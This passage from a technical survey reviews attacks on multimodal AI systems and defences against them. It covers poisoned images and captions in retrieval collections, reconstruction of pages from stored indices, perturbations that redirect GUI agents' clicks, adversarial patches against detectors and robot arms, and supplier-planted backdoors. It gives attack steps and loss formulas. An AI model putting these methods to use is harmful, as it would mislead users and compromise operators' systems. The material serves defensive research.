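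In the simplest set-up, CLIP found the best-matching image for a text question and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, answered from it. The system retrieved the planted picture for 36.0% of the questions and gave the attacker's answer for 22.4%. When the researchers also used CLIP's weights to alter the picture so that CLIP matched it more closely to the question, the rates rose to 88.8% and 56.8%. In both cases, the attacker's answer appeared about 63% as often as the planted picture, so access to the retriever made the picture more likely to be retrieved but hardly changed how LLaVA used it.

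The test used only 125 questions, and two models had failed to answer any of them without retrieval. These models therefore had little knowledge of their own that could contradict the planted picture.

Ha and colleagues also made hubs meant to spoil the answers to all questions. They report that a single planted item cut accuracy from 22.7% to 0%, but in only one configuration. On the other set of questions, between 1.6% and 23.2% of answers were still correct after the attack. This attack also needed full access to the retriever, the model that reorders the results and the model that answers.

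Attackers don't always have to alter the image. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) changed only the text attached to images and reached success rates of up to 91%. Checking only the images is therefore not enough for a collection that accepts captions from outsiders.

### Perturbed document pages

A document assistant that stores pages as images has no separate captions to falsify. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, attacked such a system with one altered page. They started from a page unrelated to the question and changed its pixels by up to 8/255 to make this loss as small as possible:

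L = 2 L_R + L_G

The retrieval loss L_R falls when the page's similarity to the target question rises and its similarity to other questions drops. The generation loss L_G falls when the answering model becomes more likely to write the attacker's answer to the target question and the correct answers to other questions. A single perturbation has to reduce both losses, and reducing one can increase the other.

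The collection held 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence. The table shows how often the altered page ranked first. GME is a 2.2-billion-parameter embedding model trained, like ColPali, to search documents. The "known set" column gives the results for an attacker who optimises the page on several models, including the ones in use.

| Retriever | One question, full access | One question, known set | One question, transfer | One question, page by Gemini | One question, page by GPT-5 | Any question, full access |
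|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 90–98% |
| ColPali | 40–60% | 40% | 0% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| GME | 60–80% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 0% |

The figures for one question are rough because each combination of models had five runs, so 40% means two successes. With full access, the page almost always reached the top five, even on ColPali and GME, which matters for assistants that read several pages.

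Perturbations computed on other models never got the malicious page retrieved. Asking a commercial model to draw a page worked better, even though it required no knowledge of the target. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 wrote the false information on the page in ordinary text, which both the retriever and the answering model can read. Typographic attacks exploit the same weakness.

Shereen and colleagues measured the second condition by giving the answering model only the poisoned page and scoring how similar its answer was to the attacker's, with 1 for an identical answer. With full access, the average score was at least 0.89 for every CLIP and GME combination and between 0.55 and 0.80 for ColPali. Failed transfer attacks still scored about 0.46, because a correct answer and a false one on the same subject share many words, so these scores are not success rates. Gemini's pages scored only 0.40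 to 0.55, so although the system often retrieved them, they rarely seem to have changed the answer much. GPT-5's pages mostly scored between 0.63 and 0.88.

The paper calls black-box attacks ineffective in its discussion of this experiment but successful in its conclusion. The results support the narrower claim that transferred perturbations failed while generated pages sometimes worked. Generated pages stopped working when each had to serve five related questions, ranking first for only 1% of the questions.

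ColPali and GME resisted the attack on all questions even when the attacker had their weights. The researchers note that the gap between images and texts, which hubs exploit, is wide in CLIP but minimal in the two newer models. ColPali's scoring rule, which uses the best-matching patch for each word, also helps. When the researchers averaged over all patches instead, the altered page ranked first for 25% of questions, up from none.

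### Edited photographs

Liang and colleagues' attack, Vis-Poison, does not depend on a particular model because it changes what the picture shows. For example, to attack a question about what Rembrandt is holding in his self-portrait as Saint Paul, it replaces the book in his hands with a sword, so both people and models will identify the object as a sword.

The attack runs in three steps:

1. A vision-language model receives the question, a genuine picture and a wrong answer, and writes instructions for the smallest edit that would make the wrong answer look right.
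2. An image editor carries out the instructions.
3. The vision-language model checks whether the edited picture clearly supports the wrong answer.

The researchers ran all this with open models on one consumer graphics card. About 73% of the edits passed the check on the first attempt.

An edited picture remains easy to retrieve because most of it is unchanged. The system's caption usually describes the whole scene and omits the edited detail, but the answering model focuses on that detail when a user asks about it. For example, a picture of a rooster with an extra toe added will probably get the caption "a rooster" but lead the model to answer a question about toes incorrectly.

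In collections of 30,000 photographs, the system retrieved 57.2% to 88.0% of the edited pictures through captions and 66.75% to 87.70% through shared embeddings. Across six answering models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the full attack succeeded in 40.16% to 65.40% of cases. These rates leave out the edits that failed the check. Counting them as failures would lower the range to about 29% to 48%, but an attacker can discard bad edits before uploading.

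Edited pictures also changed answers that models had gotten right without any picture, switching them to the attacker's answer in 62.4% of cases on average. Turning retrieval off would prevent this but reduce accuracy, because genuine pictures raised average accuracy from 49.3% to 83.6%.

Models gave the attacker's answer for 86.9% of colour edits and 83.0% of object replacements, but only 53.9% of layout edits.

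The retrieval rates would probably be lower in a collection with many genuine pictures of the same subjects. The researchers added the edited pictures to everyday photographs from COCO and Flickr30k, which contain few if any genuine pictures of the paintings, pubs and coins in the questions. In a museum's archive, an edited picture of a Rembrandt would compete with authentic photographs of the same painting.

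### Questions that a picture can't answer

Many questions about a picture ask for facts that are not visible in it, such as when a church was built or which city it belongs to. In *FAIRP* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), 801 of the 1,000 test questions were of this kind. Editing the church's appearance in the picture doesn't give the model a false construction date.

FAIRP pushes the useful evidence for these questions out of the search results. The user submits a picture with a question, and the system searches 481,782 records, each with an image and a text. The attacker takes three unrelated pictures and perturbs them until their embeddings are close to the combined embedding of the user's picture and question. The system writes its own captions for the perturbed pictures. Another term in the attack's loss keeps these captions close to those the original pictures would have received,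 so each new record looks like an ordinary picture with an accurate description. If all three records reach the top three places, the model receives no useful evidence.

FAIRP succeeded in 77.6% of cases on average when the attacker prepared pictures for each question. This rate covers only questions that the model got wrong without retrieval and right with it, which were between 35 and 262 of the 1,000, depending on the models and the marking method. Accuracy over all the questions gives a clearer picture of the harm:

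| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.4% |
| Retrieval from the clean collection | 30.4% |
| Retrieval after the attack | 17.2% |

FAIRP leaves the assistant about as accurate as it would be without retrieval. The attacker can't choose which wrong answer the assistant gives, so the attack is useful for sabotaging an assistant or hiding a fact. A seller who wants the assistant to state a particular falsehood would need one of the other attacks.

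FAIRP also requires the weights of the retriever's image encoder and of the captioning model. When the researchers tested the poisoned pictures on a different retriever, a poisoned picture reached the top three results for only 3% of questions. FAIRP is therefore a much greater threat to operators who use a public encoder than to those whose encoder is private, whereas Vis-Poison threatens both.

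### How realistic the assumptions are

| Attack | Must know in advance | Supplies text | Model access | Images given to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-PoisonRAG, one question | The question | Yes | None, or the retriever | 1 or 2 |
| One Pic, perturbed page | The question, or a sample of likely questions | No | Retriever and answering model | 1, or 5 in one test |
| One Pic, generated page | The question | Only inside the image | None | 1 |
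| Vis-Poison | The question | No | None | 1, or 3 in one test |
| FAIRP | The user's picture and question, or their category | No | Image encoder and captioning model | 3 |

An attacker can often predict the subject of a question. A seller can expect shoppers to ask what colours a chair comes in, and a company can expect customers to ask about its refund policy. The exact wording matters little. When Shereen and colleagues had a language model rephrase every question, their perturbed pages ranked as high as before, except on ColPali, where the share ranked first fell from 60% to 20%. With FAIRP, 84.4% of successful attacks still worked after rephrasing.

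FAIRP needs the user's picture, which is harder to obtain when people take their own photographs. For this case, Ju and colleagues also designed pictures to match the average embedding of a category of related queries. With 75 pictures spread over 25 categories, the attack succeeded 51.6% of the time, though they appear to have computed each average from the same queries they tested. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that most attacks on multimodal RAG assume the attacker knows future queries. Their own attack does not require this knowledge, but it does require control of the text, because it pairs optimised images with false medical reports.

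Who writes the captions depends on the product. Sellers describe their own goods, and volunteers write captions for online encyclopedias. A company that indexes pictures from emails may instead generate every caption itself. Ju and colleagues tested older attacks in such a system, including adapted versions of MM-PoisonRAG and PoisonedEye, a 2025 attack that relies on a caption containing instructions for the answering model. The attacks' success rate fell to 2.3%. Generating captions automatically is therefore a good defence against attacks that rely on false text, but it does little against Vis-Poison and FAIRP.

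The assumption that the model reads only one image is the least realistic for many products, since assistants commonly retrieve several results. It also favours the attacker. When Liang and colleagues gave the model three images instead of one, it returned the attacker's answer in 63.1% of cases, down from 70.6%. The other two images came from a collection of everyday photographs, so they probably seldom showed the right answer.

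Retrieving more results weakens these attacks most when some of the results are correct. In one set of questions, MM-PoisonRAG's answering model read two images. The system retrieved the poisoned image 99.8% of the time, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 23.0% of the time. Ha and colleagues attribute this to the genuine image beside it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar effect in text collections. When they added more passages containing correct answers, the success rate of one well-known attack fell from 62% to 11%, and that of a stronger attack fell from 88% to 50%.

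An attacker can respond by planting more images. In one of FAIRP's tests, a single poisoned picture always reached the top three results but changed the answer in only 22.8% of cases. Three poisoned pictures changed it in 95.2%. Limiting how many results can come from one uploader would make this harder, though an attacker could open several accounts.

### Checks on images and answers

The checks that Liang and colleagues tried on Vis-Poison caught few of the edits. TruFor, which detects traces of image manipulation, blocked 3.89% of a sample of 180 pictures. A text check, in which GPT-5.4 captioned each picture and other models looked for hidden instructions and compared the caption with information on the web, blocked 22.78%. It blocked every PoisonedEye item, because that attack's instructions are in plain text.

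Ha and colleagues' detectors did no better. One checked whether each caption matched its image and found none of the poisoned items, which is unsurprising because the attacker makes the two match. Another looked for odd wording and pixel noise and found at most 10.4% of the poisoned items. The researchers had set it to flag 5% of genuine items, and it flagged hubs slightly less often than that, at 3.2% to 4.0%.

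Compressing or blurring uploads doesn't reliably remove FAIRP's perturbations. Of 100 successful attacks, 93 still worked after JPEG compression, 95 after blurring and 96 after slight cropping. Shrinking the pictures to 90% of their size and enlarging them again stopped more attacks, but 74 still worked.

When Shereen and colleagues retrieved five pages instead of one, an attack prepared for one page failed. An attack prepared for five pages worked on CLIP, where the model's answers had an average similarity of 0.57 to the attacker's answer, but failed on ColPali and GME. They correctly conclude that retrieving more pages doesn't guarantee safety, but their results also suggest that it helps considerably with newer retrievers. They ran this test with only one answering model.

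They also had a second vision-language model judge whether the retrieved page and the answer each suited the question, and whether the page supported the answer. Two of the three models tested as judges rejected nearly all the attacks. An attacker who knew which judge the system used could add it to the loss and get past it in most cases. But perturbations made to fool one judge didn't fool the others, so a judge the attacker can't identify may still help against perturbed pages. It would probably help less against Vis-Poison, where the picture is relevant and supports the false answer.

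### Recovering pages from a stored index

The attacks described so far add images to the collection, but the stored index can also leak what is already there. A company may keep confidential documents on its own servers but store their index with an outside database provider, assuming nobody can read a page from the lists of numbers in the index.

Liu, Zhang and Xiao showed in *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (October 2026) that this assumption is unsafe for document retrievers like ColPali. The main retriever they attacked stores a vector of 320 numbers for each 32-by-32-pixel patch, in reading order. An average page has 1,241 vectors, or about 397,000 numbers, compared with 1,024 in Clipstral's embedding of a whole image.

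Their attacker has the stored index but none of the pages. He works in three steps:

1. He identifies the encoder by comparing the stored vectors with those that public encoders produce. This was correct in all 26,000 tests with 13 encoders.
2. He works out the page's shape. Vectors for patches directly above one another tend to be similar, so the pattern repeats once per row. This gave the right shape for 99.2% of pages.
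3. He runs an image generator that starts from random noise and draws the page, guided by the vectors. The researchers trained it on about 683,000 public pages and their indexes.

The redrawn pages contained 47.4% of the original words and 45.0% of the numbers, capitalised words and acronyms, which are more likely to be sensitive. Some overlap is expected by chance because similar documents share vocabulary. Using the most similar training page instead would have recovered 23.4% of the words and 14.6% of these potentially sensitive items. In one table, chosen as an example, the generator got 59 of 60 numbers right. But it can also draw a plausible wrong digit, and the attacker has no direct way to tell which numbers are correct.

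The researchers also used each redrawn page as a query against the index of all 19,252 pages. The original page ranked first 98.4% of the time, so the redrawn pages kept much more of the original than one would judge from the legible words alone.

They tested two protections that take little compute. Pooling merges similar vectors, so fewer are stored. Shuffling stores all the vectors in random order, which doesn't affect search because the score uses the best-matching patch for each word, wherever it is on the page.

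| Stored index | Words recovered | Original page ranked first | Search quality kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 47.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| Pooled to a third | 7.6% | 1.1% | 99.2% |
| Pooled to a ninth | 8.1% | 0.5% | 97.8% |
| Shuffled | 8.4% | 3.8% | 100% |
| Shuffled, then put back in order | 23.1% | 93.5% | 100% |

A follow-up attack largely undid the shuffling. The encoder processes the whole page to compute each vector, so each vector contains some information about its patch's position. The researchers trained a model to predict that position and used it to put the vectors back in order. The original page then ranked first 93.5% of the time. The wording was harder to restore, because small errors in position garble lines of text. The attack recovered 23.1% of the words, no more than the most similar training page would, but it recovered 21.2% of the sensitive items, compared with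 14.6% for that page.

Pooling protected against the attack with little loss of search quality. The evidence is limited, because the researchers didn't try to work out where on the page the merged vectors came from, which a better attack might do. They also didn't test adding noise, storing the vectors less precisely or encrypting the search.

The risk also depends on the retriever. With a second, smaller retriever, pages redrawn from the unprotected index retrieved the original 70.2% of the time but contained only 7.9% of its words. Restoring the order of a shuffled index raised the share of originals ranked first from 0.6% to only 11.2%.

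Someone with a copy of a document can check whether a company holds it by encoding the copy with the same public model and looking for matching vectors in the index, without reconstructing anything. Pooling would probably not prevent this, since they could pool their own vectors in the same way. An operator should therefore protect the index and its backups with the same access controls as the documents.

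## Attacks on systems that locate objects and buttons

In a grounding system, a wrong match can put a box around the wrong object or direct a click to the wrong button, and other software may act on that result before a person checks it.

### Finding the object a phrase describes

Shen and colleagues tested whether images altered to mislead a retrieval model also mislead a grounding model. They computed RAO's perturbations on the version of ALBEF trained for retrieval, with a budget of 2/255, and applied them to the version trained for grounding. On RefCOCO+, average accuracy over three sets of phrases fell from 56.87% to 42.10%. SGA lowered it to 48.20%, and the best of the other earlier attacks lowered it to 44.29%, so RAO's lead was small in this test.

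ALBEF uses its matching score to locate the region a phrase describes, so anything that disturbs the score can also change which region it picks. Both versions of ALBEF start from the same pretrained weights, so the result shows transfer between tasks within one model family. The result may also overstate what an attacker who controls only the image could do, because RAO normally changes a word of the text as well, and the paper's main text doesn't state whether the phrases were left unchanged.

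The closest evidence from a different model concerns captions. Shen and colleagues gave pictures altered using ALBEF to a BLIP model that writes captions. Its CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions, fell 21%, from 133.02 to 104.58. The altered pictures clearly impaired a second model, but BLIP is closely related to ALBEF, and writing a caption doesn't require locating anything. A detector such as Grounding DINO differs more from ALBEF because it draws its own boxes instead of choosing among regions proposed by another program. The ALBEF figures are therefore weak evidence about a product that uses such a detector.

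### Making an agent miss a button

Most agents that operate a screen write the click position as digits on a scale from 0 to 1000, so an error in the hundreds digit moves the click furthest. In one common test set, the median element an attacker might target covers 0.8% of the screen, equal to a square 89 units wide. Changing the hundreds digit by one moves a click from the centre of that square to outside it, but changing the tens or units digit by one leaves the click inside.

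*On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2025), the first study of these attacks, ignored this structure. It tested models that find elements in a graphical user interface (GUI). Two of them, OS-Atlas and UGround, have about 7 billion parameters each and build on the same general model, Qwen2-VL. The test set, ScreenSpot-v2, contains 1,272 tasks on desktop, web and mobile screens. Each task pairs a screenshot with an instruction and the element the model should click.

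With a budget of 16/255, the researchers tried two attacks:

- The first needs only the image encoder. It pushes the screenshot's embedding away from the original, without aiming the click anywhere in particular. It cut the number of correct clicks by 59.00% on OS-Atlas and 41.32% on UGround.
- The second needs the whole model. It raises the probability of the text that would put the click in the top left corner of the screen, in an area covering 0.04% of it. It succeeded in 0.43% of cases on OS-Atlas and 9.85% on UGround.

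Those figures are for high-resolution screenshots. When the researchers reduced the screenshots to about 200,000 pixels, a tenth of a full HD screen, redirection to the corner rose to 3.66% and 23.30%. Accuracy without an attack also fell, from 82.33% to 44.85% on OS-Atlas and from 86.81% to 70.20% on UGround. Shrinking screenshots to save computing time therefore makes an agent less accurate and easier to attack.

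### MissClick

Ran and Zhao built their attack, published in August 2026, around the value of each digit. For every position, the model assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. MissClick uses these to calculate an expected coordinate:

expected coordinate = Σ_j a_j Σ_v v p_j(v)

Here p_j(v) is the probability of digit v at position j, and a_j is the place value of that position (100, 10 or 1). The expected coordinate changes smoothly with the pixels, unlike the digits the model writes, so the attacker can follow its gradient. To make the agent miss, MissClick moves the expected click as far as possible from the correct one.

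Suppose the model gives the hundreds digit a 60% chance of being 2 and a 40% chance of being 7. The expected digit is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 7 = 4, and the model writes 2 because 2 is more likely. If the perturbation changes the chances to 30% and 70%, the expected digit rises to 5.5 and the model writes 7, which moves the click halfway across the screen.

The example also shows why redirection needs a different method. An attacker who wants a 4 already has an expected digit of 4 at the start, but the model writes 2. For redirection, MissClick therefore raises the probability of each wanted digit directly, by minimising

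−Σ_j a_j log p_j(wanted digit) / Σ_j a_j

The weights a_j make the hundreds digit count a hundred times as much as the last digit. On OS-Atlas, the target hundreds digit had an average probability of 92%, and the target last digit 18%. A wrong last digit often doesn't matter, because the click only has to land somewhere on the chosen button. With equal weights, redirection succeeded in 35.24% of cases on OS-Atlas and 50.69% on UGround, compared with 44.86% and 62.67% for MissClick.

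The table compares MissClick with the two methods from the 2025 study, which Ran and Zhao reran under their own conditions. All the attacks use a budget of 16/255. For the last two columns, they computed the altered screenshot on one model and used it on the other.

| Attack | OS-Atlas, full access | UGround, full access | OS-Atlas to UGround | UGround to OS-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss, by attacking the encoder | 58.45% | 42.21% | 14.16% | 54.72% |
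| Miss, MissClick | 75.07% | 72.93% | 17.01% | 38.56% |
| Redirect, by the 2025 method | 13.13% | 15.61% | 1.75% | 4.16% |
| Redirect, MissClick | 44.86% | 62.67% | 3.37% | 8.71% |

The older redirection method did better here than in the 2025 study, probably because the targets were real buttons and fields instead of a tiny corner. Most of the remaining improvement comes from how MissClick treats digits. Redirection succeeded less often when targets were farther away. In the quarter of tasks with the farthest targets, it succeeded in 32.0% of cases on OS-Atlas and 52.0% on UGround.

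All of MissClick's outputs were valid coordinates, so the misses are clicks in the wrong place. The attack also worked with less visible changes in a smaller test with a budget of 4/255, where the models missed in about 54% of cases and redirection succeeded in 24.91% on OS-Atlas and 34.67% on UGround.

Redirection transferred poorly even though the two models are related. A click at a random point would hit the median target 0.8% of the time, so a 3.37% success rate is better than chance but of little use to an attacker who needs a particular agent to press a particular button. Making the agent miss transferred better. The simpler attack on the encoder did best when transferred from UGround to OS-Atlas, where it caused misses in 54.72% of cases, almost as often as when the attacker had OS-Atlas's own weights. The two models probably still process images in similar ways but turn the result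 into coordinate digits differently. An operator whose agent builds on a public model should therefore expect an outsider to disrupt its clicks more easily than steer them.

These experiments also gave the attacker more control than a real one usually has. The perturbation covered the whole screenshot, and the attacker knew the screenshot and the user's instruction when computing it. Someone who buys an advertisement controls one rectangle of the screen and has to guess the rest. An attacker who owns the website controls much more of what the agent sees, but can also move or relabel the site's buttons instead of using a perturbation.

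### Compression and blur

Ran and Zhao also tested the models on the altered screenshots after JPEG compression at quality 75 and, separately, after a slight blur. Each cell gives the figure for OS-Atlas first, then UGround.

| Processing | Accuracy without attack | Misses under attack | Redirections under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.20% / 88.29% | 75.07% / 72.93% | 44.86% / 62.67% |
| JPEG | 79.25% / 87.50% | 19.61% / 16.83% | 4.55% / 3.75% |
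| Blur | 80.82% / 87.66% | 20.92% / 13.09% | 3.12% / 2.25% |

OS-Atlas lost up to 4.95 points of accuracy, while UGround lost less than one. Processing itself causes some of the remaining misses. JPEG compression alone turned at least 6% of OS-Atlas's correct clicks into wrong ones, so the attack accounts for only part of the 19.61%.

These are good results for a measure that takes so little computation, but the attack did not account for the processing. An attacker who expects compression can optimise the screenshot to survive it, as Zhu and colleagues did with their most retrievable images, and compression would then probably protect much less. The section "Screening uploads, queries and the index" covers this kind of defence more generally.

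### Errors without an attacker

Agents also misclick when nobody is attacking them. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) took 390 steps from saved web pages and changed each page in controlled ways. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models: Qwen2.5-VL and two versions of it trained further to operate screens, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1.

Setting the browser zoom to 70% lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of instruction. Randomising button order and visual style had almost no effect on average accuracy, but it changed whether the click was right in 14.9% of 4,680 predictions, with 378 going from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. An operator who compares only average accuracy before and after a redesign would miss nearly all of these changes.

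The wording of the instruction affected accuracy most. The models found between 86.9% and 92.8% of elements named in the instruction, as in "click the Submit button". When elements were identified by position instead, as in "click the button above Email", accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for GTA1, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5.

Training on altered pages didn't solve the problem. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a small set of added weights in UI-TARS-1.5 on about 25,000 examples, and its accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions fell from 85.3% to 77.2%. They tried only this lightweight form of fine-tuning, so more thorough training might still help.

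A wrong click is poor evidence of an attack, because even the best of these models missed 7% of plainly named elements on unaltered pages. An attacker may also be able to exploit these ordinary errors without computing any perturbation. Wang and colleagues found that the models sometimes click on text that matches the instruction, such as the label "First Name", instead of the field below it. An advertisement that displays "Checkout" in large letters might attract clicks in the same way, much like the typographic attacks on CLIP, though GUI-Perturbed didn't test this.

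The study covers only small models from one family, and they were shown only web pages. Larger agents may make fewer of these errors, so operators should measure the error rate with their own agent and pages.

### Patches in front of a camera

An attacker in a room or on a street can put a printed patch in a camera's view, but can't make small changes to every pixel of its picture. The patch covers only a small area but can have any pattern. To make it work from different positions, the attacker optimises the pattern over many pictures while varying the patch's angle and brightness.

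Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, computed a patch against each of 11 models that find people in pictures. Six were detectors, and five were small vision-language models that give a box's coordinates as text. The researchers placed the patch on the person's chest or middle, where a shirt print might be. They counted only pictures in which the model still found the person behind a plain grey square of the same size, so that covering part of the body couldn't by itself produce a success.

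The patches defeated the detectors in 18.2% to 78.3% of these pictures and the vision-language models in 9.2% to 57.7%. The two versions of Grounding DINO failed in 54.9% and 63.6% of them. Replacing a detector with a vision-language model therefore does not by itself prevent these attacks.

When the models failed, they drew no box, drew one around the patch, or drew one somewhere else. Models that first check whether the object is present mostly drew no box. Those that write coordinates as ordinary text nearly always drew a box in the wrong place, because the attack could change the coordinates but seldom stop the model from giving any.

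Liang, Luo and Yuan consider a wrong box more dangerous than a missing one because later software can't tell it from a correct answer. That is true for a robot fetching a cup that is known to be on the table, since an empty answer signals an error. But a yard watched by a security camera may really be empty, so if the camera reports nobody, its software can't tell whether an intruder has been hidden.

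The form of failure can also change with the setting. On test pictures similar to those used to make the patch, InternVL3-2B drew no box in 56.7% of cases and a misplaced one in 1.0%. On street scenes filmed from a car, the figures were 4.6% and 29.5%. The wording of the prompt also affected the failure rate. One patch caused MiniCPM-V 4.6 to fail on 9.2% of pictures with the prompt the researchers had used to make it, and on 42.7% when they rephrased the request. A low failure rate with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

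Despite the word "physical" in the title, the researchers added all these patches to the pictures digitally, with full access to each model. One of the picture collections does show people in real shirts with patches that others had designed against older detectors, and each of the 11 models found at least 95% of the people wearing them. Old patches can evidently stop working when an operator changes the model, though an attacker can make new ones.

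### Patches that disrupt robots

Robots increasingly run vision-language-action models, which take a camera picture and an instruction and produce the arm's next movements. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a printed patch on a real robot arm that had to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they placed the patch in the camera's view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back. In other runs, the patch made the arm move forward incorrectly.

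This shows that the attack can still work after the effects of printing, lighting and a real camera. The test covers only one task with one fixed camera, and the main text gives no success rate for the real arm, so the test doesn't show how reliably the attack works.

The attack, called DURA, starts from an ordinary picture and uses an image generator to change it in ways that still look natural. It can work from the robot's responses alone. At each of 100 steps, it tries up to 2,048 variants of the patch and favours changes that bring the robot's movements closer to the ones the attacker wants. One patch can therefore take more than 200,000 queries, which is feasible for someone running the same model on their own computer but hard to do unnoticed on another person's robot.

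In simulation, these patches made the robot model OpenVLA fail in 86.0% of attempts. It failed in 23.5% of attempts with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one, so almost half of the failures with the attack patches would have occurred with any picture in that place. A second model, π0-FAST, failed in every attempt with the attack patches and in 20.8% with a harmless one.

An attacker without such access needs a patch that works on models other than the one used to compute it. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed a patch on OpenVLA and used it on OpenVLA-OFT, a version with improved fine-tuning. Their method changes the image features as much as possible and draws the model's attention from the objects to the patch. It also makes the patch's features resemble those of words such as "put" and "left", to conflict with the user's instruction.

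The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four groups of simulated tasks normally completed 98.25% of them. With the patch in view, it completed 5.75%, compared with 41.25% for the best earlier patches. Versions trained separately on each group were less affected, and their completion rate fell from 97.00% to 43.50%.

Both robot papers also report results for a "physical" setting, meaning that the model used to make the patch was trained on recordings of real robots. The patch was still tested in simulation. In this setting, the patch made by Lu, Yu and colleagues lowered the jointly trained model's success rate to 40.25%.

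OpenVLA-OFT is a direct descendant of the surrogate, so these results are evidence that the attack transfers between related models. When Han and colleagues ran the same attack against π0-FAST, which has a different design, the robot failed in 26.0% of attempts, only about five points more than with a harmless patch. However, they were comparing this attack with their own and may have tuned it less carefully. Lu, Yu and colleagues report that their method also beats earlier patches against π0, a model related to π0-FAST. On these figures, an operator who fine-tunes a public robot model should assume that outsiders can disrupt it, but the threat to an unrelated private model is much less certain.

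### Backdoors from a supplier

The attacks described so far leave the model intact, but a company that pays a supplier to adapt a detector to its own objects also risks receiving a model with a backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2026) shows how a supplier could do this to Grounding DINO without changing its original weights. The supplier adds a small set of learned inputs, about 200,000 numbers, to the image and text encoders and trains them on the customer's pictures together with copies that carry a small patch, the trigger.

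On six image datasets, 75% to 100% of objects carrying the trigger received the label the attacker chose. The trigger was only a tenth of the object's width and height. In another version, the trigger made the detector miss objects.

Ordinary acceptance tests wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because the adapted detector was more accurate than the original on clean pictures. On one set of traffic pictures, its score rose from 61.5 to 64.9. Randomly deleting half of each picture in that set reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 79% to 63% and lowered the detector's score to 43.9. Changing the search term from "Bus" to "A Bus" reduced the success rate to 4%, but changing it to "Buses" left the rate at 71%. A supplier could also train the backdoor on several wordings.

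Customers are safer if they do the adaptation in-house or keep control of the training code and data. A customer who suspects this kind of adaptation can remove the added inputs and return to the original detector, which is less accurate.

### Checks between the model and the action

All the defences above with measured results change the model's input, for example by compressing the screenshot or rewording the prompt. Another approach is to assume the model will sometimes be wrong and check each action before it takes effect. None of these attack studies included such a check, so their success rates don't show how much it would help.

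A browser keeps a structured list of a web page's elements, with their types, labels and positions. Before the agent clicks, software can look up which element is at that position and compare its label with the agent's intended target. In one of Ran and Zhao's examples, MissClick moves a click from a quantity field to the checkout button. The perturbation changes the screenshot but not the page's structure, so the lookup would return "Checkout" and the software could stop the click. The same check would catch many of the ordinary errors that Wang and colleagues found.

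The comparison needs a reliable record of the agent's intended target. Some agents provide one because they use one model to plan each step and another to find the element. GTA1, for example, can work with a separate planner. The planner's instruction is a better record than the grounding model's explanation, because models can name the right element in their reasoning and then output coordinates somewhere else, as Wang and colleagues observed.

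A structure check can fail on a malicious website because the site's owner writes the page's labels as well as its pictures and can label a payment button "Continue". Remote desktops and some graphics programs also provide no useful list of elements to check against, and many icons have no label. The check therefore works best against an attacker who controls only an image on a legitimate page, such as an advertiser or the sender of a message.

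Payments, messages, deletions and new permissions can also require the user's approval. The browser or the payment service should request it, based on what the click would actually do. If the agent decides when to ask, a redirected click can bypass the safeguard, for example when the agent mistakes a payment button for one that changes a quantity. The request should show the payee and amount from the payment system, not the agent's summary. Requests should be rare, since people who have to approve every click are likely to stop reading them.

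Where no page structure exists, a second grounding model could check the first. In Ran and Zhao's transfer tests, a screenshot that targeted one model redirected the other in at most 8.71% of cases. If the agent clicked only when both models chose the same element, most attacks aimed at one model would fail. The two models found the right element in 84.20% and 88.29% of ordinary tasks, so both were right in between 72% and 84% of tasks. Requiring agreement would hold up roughly 16% to 28% of normal clicks, which is too many for routine browsing but may be acceptable for payments. An attacker who knew both models could optimise the screenshot against both at once, and the transfer tests don't show how well that would work.

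A separate controller can limit a robot arm's speed, force and area of movement, whatever the camera shows. These limits would reduce the harm from a wrong movement, but they wouldn't catch a patch that makes the arm freeze, because a motionless arm stays within them. A timer that alerts someone when a task stalls would cover that case.

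## Training encoders to resist attacks

Checking an agent's actions limits the damage from a wrong match, but the model stays as easy to mislead as before. An operator can also train the encoder on attacked pictures so that small pixel changes move its embeddings less. Researchers call this adversarial fine-tuning when it starts from a finished model such as CLIP. The training repeats two steps for each batch of pictures:

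1. It holds the encoder's weights fixed and uses projected gradient descent to find, for each picture, a perturbation within the budget that makes the encoder's error as large as possible.
2. It holds the perturbations fixed and changes the weights to reduce the error on the altered pictures.

As a formula, the training looks for

min_θ average_(x, t) [ max_{|δ_i| ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), t) ]

Here x is a training picture, t is its paired text, δ is the perturbation and ε is the budget. The encoder f has weights θ, and the loss L is large when the altered picture's embedding matches the text poorly. The inner "max" is the attack, the outer "min" is the training, and the average is over all training pairs.

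Suppose a photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 to a wrong one. With CLIP's usual scale of γ = 100, the penalty is almost zero, so ordinary training on this photograph would barely change the weights. If the attack changes the similarities to 0.18 and 0.24, the penalty rises to about 6. The second step then adjusts the weights so that the same perturbation does less harm, and the next attack has to exploit a different weakness.

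### What an attacked picture has to match

The best-known methods differ mainly in the loss. TeCoA (2022) uses a loss based on class names. For example, it trains the encoder to match an attacked photograph of a dog to "This is a photo of a dog" more closely than to the same sentence with any other ImageNet class name.

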